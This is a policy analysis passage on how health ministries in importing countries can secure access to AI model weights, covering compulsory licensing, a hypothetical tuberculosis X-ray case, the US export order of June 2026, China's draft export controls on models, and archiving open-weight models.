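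India has agreed detailed chapters on digital trade with the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. In *Democratising AI*, a collection edited by Chandola and Sarma (2026), the trade lawyer Shailja Singh argues that developing countries too often respond to rules that others have drafted, and suggests that India lead them in writing a model text. That text could specify that the ban on demanding source code does not cover weights a government needs for public health. Countries could settle this far more easily before signing an agreement than in a dispute afterwards.

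### Proposals for compulsory access to AI

Most proposals to compel access to AI would require a company to serve customers but leave the weights with the developer. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a few companies dominate important layers of the AI industry, such as chips and cloud computing. They would borrow from the rules for railways, telephone networks and power companies, including a duty to treat customers alike. Such a rule would help a clinic if a developer refused to serve it or charged it more than others, but not if the clinic's internet connection failed.

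The proposal to make leading laboratories release small "analog" versions of their models goes further because it would compel publication. A clinic could run a model that small, but the developer would choose what to leave out, and the model might answer questions about malaria poorly.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about telephone networks, the US Supreme Court set out the usual objections to compulsory sharing: that it can reduce investment, that it can help competitors collude, and that courts are badly placed to set prices and terms. Judging by the earlier figures for Meta's industry, the effect of publication on AI investment depends mostly on its timing. The Microsoft case gives good support to the objection about prices and terms, because the Commission and the company spent years arguing over the quality of the documents and the size of the royalty. India avoided much of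 this trouble by tying Bayer's royalty to Natco's sales. A ministry that runs a model for free in public hospitals has no sales, so it would need another basis for payment, such as a fee per patient.

### An example: a ministry and a closed diagnostic model

Suppose a health ministry wants a model that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. A foreign company sells it through an API for $1 an image, and the country's clinics take a million X-rays a year. Many clinics have poor internet connections, so the ministry wants a copy of the weights. The figures are assumptions.

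The ministry first asks the company for a licence, as India's law would have required Natco to do. Asking takes almost no effort. The company declines because it fears a leak.

Next the ministry looks for a patent to license. If the company never applied for one in the country, there is nothing to override. If it has a patent on the training method, the ministry can issue a compulsory licence under Article 31, without further negotiation because the use is public and non-commercial. But the licence only gives the ministry the right to build a similar model itself. It still needs engineers to train the model and thousands of X-rays with reliable diagnoses.

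The ministry then turns to competition law. Several companies sell software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, so the supplier is probably not dominant and the case is likely to fail. If the company were the only supplier, the authority could probably order it to keep serving the clinics through the API. To get the weights, the ministry would have to show that no other remedy would be enough.

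Parliament can instead pass a law allowing compulsory licences for trade secrets. The ministry's lawyers check the country's trade agreements for a source-code clause and decide the risk is acceptable. The ministry then orders the company to deliver the weights in confidence for a fee, and this order may well be lawful. But the files are on computers abroad, the company has no office or staff in the country, and a court in its home country is unlikely to enforce the order. The company stops selling in the ministry's country, and the ministry's clinics lose the model.

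The attempt could end differently if the company had already installed encrypted copies of the model in hospitals with poor internet connections. The state could then order local staff to keep those copies running, although the company might still withhold the decryption key or let the software licence expire. Even with working copies, the ministry would need the program that prepares each image for the model, a regulator's approval for any changes, and someone to check the results whenever hospitals bought new X-ray machines.

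A negotiated licence is more promising. The clinics now pay $1 million a year, of which the company keeps $800,000 after running costs. Suppose the ministry offers $600,000 a year for a confidential copy and spends $200,000 on its own machines and staff. It would save $200,000 a year, and its clinics could work offline. The company would earn $200,000 less than now, but $600,000 more than if it lost the contract. The company has a reason to accept only if it believes the ministry would otherwise use another model, just as Novartis had reason to believe that Thailand could buy its drug from India. The ministry can make that credible by testing an open-weight alternative on its own X-rays before the talks begin.

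## When the supplying country closes access: the American order of June 2026 and China's draft rules

A ministry can threaten to switch to an open-weight model only while somebody keeps publishing good ones. Most of the leading closed models come from the United States, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In 2026 both governments moved to control who could use their countries' models abroad. The United States briefly cut foreigners off from two closed models, and China proposed licences for exporting the weights of its largest and best models.

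### The American order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities in its brief *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

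American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. It is much less clear whether using a model on someone else's computers counts as an export, since the weights stay where they are. In 2009 guidance, the department treated remote computing as a service outside the export rules. Anthropic complied with the order without waiting for a court to decide.

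The order was in force for at most 24 days, as Shenzhen's official trade bulletin of 6 July listed its revocation. If a similar order had covered the model that Penda Health uses in Kenya, it could have affected up to 26,000 patient visits.

The Commerce Department had far more leverage over Anthropic than any importing country has. The order's effect went beyond what the department had asked for, because Americans also lost access. A foreign hospital with a signed contract would have had no remedy against the department.

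Two weeks after the order, former American officials discussed its effects at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Saif Khan said many more countries were calling for AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI they depend on. He expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones, "at least on the margin" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)).

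R Street's *Model Panic* notes that Z.AI released such a model, GLM-5.2, under a permissive licence on 13 June. That was one day after the order, too soon to have been a response to it.

India's debate moved in the same direction later in the year, when its IT ministry looked for open-weight models to run in India. The American order was probably not the only reason, because India was already funding its own models. But many of the models India could download were Chinese, and China's government was also considering restrictions.

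### From private talks to a draft

In early July Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable (Webster, 2026). Some observers took his encouragement as settling the matter, but Webster, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese officials routinely insist on both aims even when they conflict. In August Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, predicted a compromise in which developers could publish basic models freely, the strongest models would need a security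 review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

The draft of 16 October partly fits that prediction. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. The six include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. They also include models that are trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category of data, and offered as services.

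### Which models would need a licence

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (in practice, weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation of overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency or similar qualities.

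The licence requirement would cover the weights, copies from earlier stages of training, the source code, the model's design, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four models had more than 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8.

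A model can pass the size threshold while staying far below the compute threshold if it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network is active for each token. Judging by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights per token. At six operations per active weight per token, its developer could train it on about 175 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁶ operations. If all 2.4 trillion weights were active for every token, training would reach that total after about 7 trillion tokens.

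Developers can avoid the size test by keeping their models just under 2 trillion weights, but Alibaba said in September that it intended to build models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking test is the hardest to predict because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. A modest model could need a licence if enough people use it, because it is cheap, to put it in the top ten for usage. A developer that publishes its weights on launch day may have exported them before anyone has ranked the model.

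The draft has a separate rule for models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that these models could need a licence even if the data never left China. A developer could avoid the requirement by keeping important data to no more than 0.1% of the training data and taking other precautions, or if the important data were already lawfully public. A small model trained on Chinese hospital records to read scans might therefore need a licence, even though it would be no use to a hacker.

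### What foreign users could still get

How a foreign hospital obtains a restricted model would matter as much as which model it chooses. The table is based on answers to questions from China's commerce ministry, as published by the state news agency Xinhua.

| What the hospital uses | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No licence |
| A light version on a local device | No licence |
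| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| New weights that the developer posts online | Automatic licence |
| A copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A private copy on the hospital's computers | Ordinary licence |

The American order had stopped people from using hosted models. China's draft rules would control the transfer of weights but not the use of hosted models. A clinic that only needs an API could keep using even the strongest Chinese model, but a hospital that needs to keep patients' records in its own building could have more difficulty, because it would need the weights to run a model there.

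China's draft rules would make it easier to publish a restricted model openly than to license it confidentially to one hospital, because publication would get an automatic licence while a private transfer would go through the ordinary procedure. That is odd for a security measure, since a confidential copy is much less likely to reach an attacker. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, and it may also value the influence that widely used models bring.

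The ministry says it would grant the automatic licence almost as soon as a developer applies. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what this would mean in practice, and thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A foreign hospital that rents an open-weight model from such a company could be affected even if its own staff never download anything.

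Developers would also have to notify the government before each major release, giving officials a chance to object. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so.

### What developers did meanwhile

The announcement immediately required anyone exporting a listed technology to register with the commerce ministry first, until the final catalogue is in force. Licensing weights to a foreign user counts as exporting. Six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licences, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (roughly, "DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered, and completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing"). State media had an interest in calming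 foreign customers, but the example suggests that registration need not take long.

Alibaba became less open with its models. By April, before the talks with the ministry became public, it had kept its top model private for the first time. According to the Atlantic Council, it promised in July to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. By mid-November it had launched a newer flagship model without publishing the weights.

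Ding and Anderson present that launch as one of several cautious moves after the export proposal, but commercial reasons could also explain it. Alibaba had already put a revenue threshold in the licence for Qwen3.8-Max, and the draft offered automatic approval to developers who published. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, had attributed the April decision to company strategy because other Chinese developers kept publishing. That argument also applies to the autumn release, though less strongly, because the government had by then shown it was willing to intervene.

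The export proposal better explains why Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro have reduced hacking abilities. Automatic licences would presumably not help a developer whose model contained a banned technology, so removing hacking abilities before publication is a sensible precaution. Z.AI had started with a different precaution in August, when it reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights.

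The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later the catalogue was still a proposal, and *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, defended it as a routine revision. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the final version takes effect. The draft could therefore increase the supply of open-weight models for a few months before reducing it.

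### Why controls must come before publication

Before publication, a developer may hold the only copies of a model's weights. Its government knows which company to order and can punish it for disobeying. The government can also require a licence to transfer the weights or a test before their release.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of that control, because copies soon reach people in dozens of countries, most of whom have no dealings with that government. American export rules also generally exclude published technology, and Cheung and Wang list the lack of American legal tools against published weights as one reason Beijing supports open models.

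Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server room. Cloud companies are another, because many users rent a model instead of running it themselves. A government can also stop the developer from supplying the next version. None of these measures would remove a small model already on a clinic's laptop.

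Political decisions abroad therefore pose little threat to the models that importing countries have already downloaded, but they could cut off access to future ones. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October paper by Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, describes China's draft rules as a sign of a "potential shift" in the country's long support for open weights.

### How dependent importing countries are

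CNAS also maintains an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of its 50 language-model projects, 40 disclose how they are building their model. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's creators, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and four do both. More than half of the 40 therefore rely at least partly on weights published by others.

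Rich countries also build on foreign open-weight models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model uses Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, though its developers have also made a version based on Switzerland's Apertus.

American lawmakers see a deliberate strategy in this. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Lawfare makes a similar argument about developing countries, noting that Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier to compete with the first, to regain some control over its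 telephone network.

The comparison with telephone networks works well for services around a model, such as hosting, technical support and updates, but less well for the weights. A telephone network needs spare parts and engineers from its supplier, whereas a hospital can run downloaded weights on ordinary AI hardware and replace them without rebuilding physical infrastructure. The danger is that staff, software and later national models come to depend on one family of models, and its developer then stops releasing new versions.

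### Keeping copies, and how long they last

The cheapest protection is to save good models while they are available. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes compressed, fits on an external hard drive. A useful archive would also contain the program that runs the model, the licence, a way to check that the files are intact, and test results on local tasks. Engineers should run the archived model at least once a year, since new hardware may not support old software. Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights that the developer cannot revoke, but other licences may grant weaker rights.

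The weights do not wear out, and Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* counts this stability as an advantage. But an old model lacks information about new drugs or changes in the law, and attackers learn new ways to manipulate it. Staff can supply current guidelines in the prompt, as Penda does, though this will not fix weak reasoning.

A general model can be far behind the best models and still be useful. By one estimate, the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models, yet the canton of Ticino chose Apertus for translation. If developers stopped publishing open models tomorrow and closed models kept improving at the same pace, an archived copy of the best open model, now four to seven months behind, would take another 17 to 20 months to fall two years behind.

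It would remain useful for longer than that in undemanding work. The following periods are planning assumptions, not measurements:

| Use | When to plan a replacement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defending computer systems | After 6 months | Attackers get stronger models |
| Advice to clinicians | After 1–2 years | Newer models may prevent more errors |
| Translation and summaries | After 3 years or more | The task changes slowly |
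| Weather forecasting | After 5 years or more | Old training data stays relevant |

The figure for weather has the best support, since most of the AI models that researchers compared for India's 2025 monsoon forecasts were trained on data ending around 2018. For clinical advice, a ministry should compare the archived model with current ones every year and replace it when the difference affects patients.

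### Paying for a model or negotiating access

A country can also fund its own model, and the computing is not always expensive. Sarvam's subsidy was about $11 million, and outside analysts put the computing for South Korea's Motif model at about $15 million. India can easily afford such sums. A small country could not justify spending that much for one health service, but several small countries could share the cost.

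If Alibaba stopped publishing its Qwen models, developers of a national model based on Qwen would need another base for their next version. Training from scratch avoids that problem but still requires chips, most of which come from American companies. Washington has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so a government worried about American orders should not assume that its chip supply is safe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

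Importing countries have some choice of supplier. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Motif's model came out after the American order, and neither is Chinese. A hospital that tests models from at least two countries can switch more quickly if one government closes access. Testing costs much less than training a model, and most ministries should do it first.

Negotiation may help with future releases. China has promised easier technology exports for joint training, technology sharing or rule-making when the recipient belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Homeland Security News Wire notes that an institution able to distribute a resource can also ration it. China has also promised automatic licences for restricted technology in public health emergencies and humanitarian relief. It made that promise while discussing biomedicine,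 so a ministry should ask whether it covers AI models.

A government negotiating with either supplier should ask for advance notice of any restriction and an exemption for health services that already depend on a model. The supplying state has to make this promise, because a company cannot guarantee that its government won't restrict access. For a closed model, the importing government could also ask the developer to place an encrypted copy in the country before any dispute, with a local custodian holding the key. The supplying state might have to license that transfer, and it is more likely to agree before a crisis than during one.
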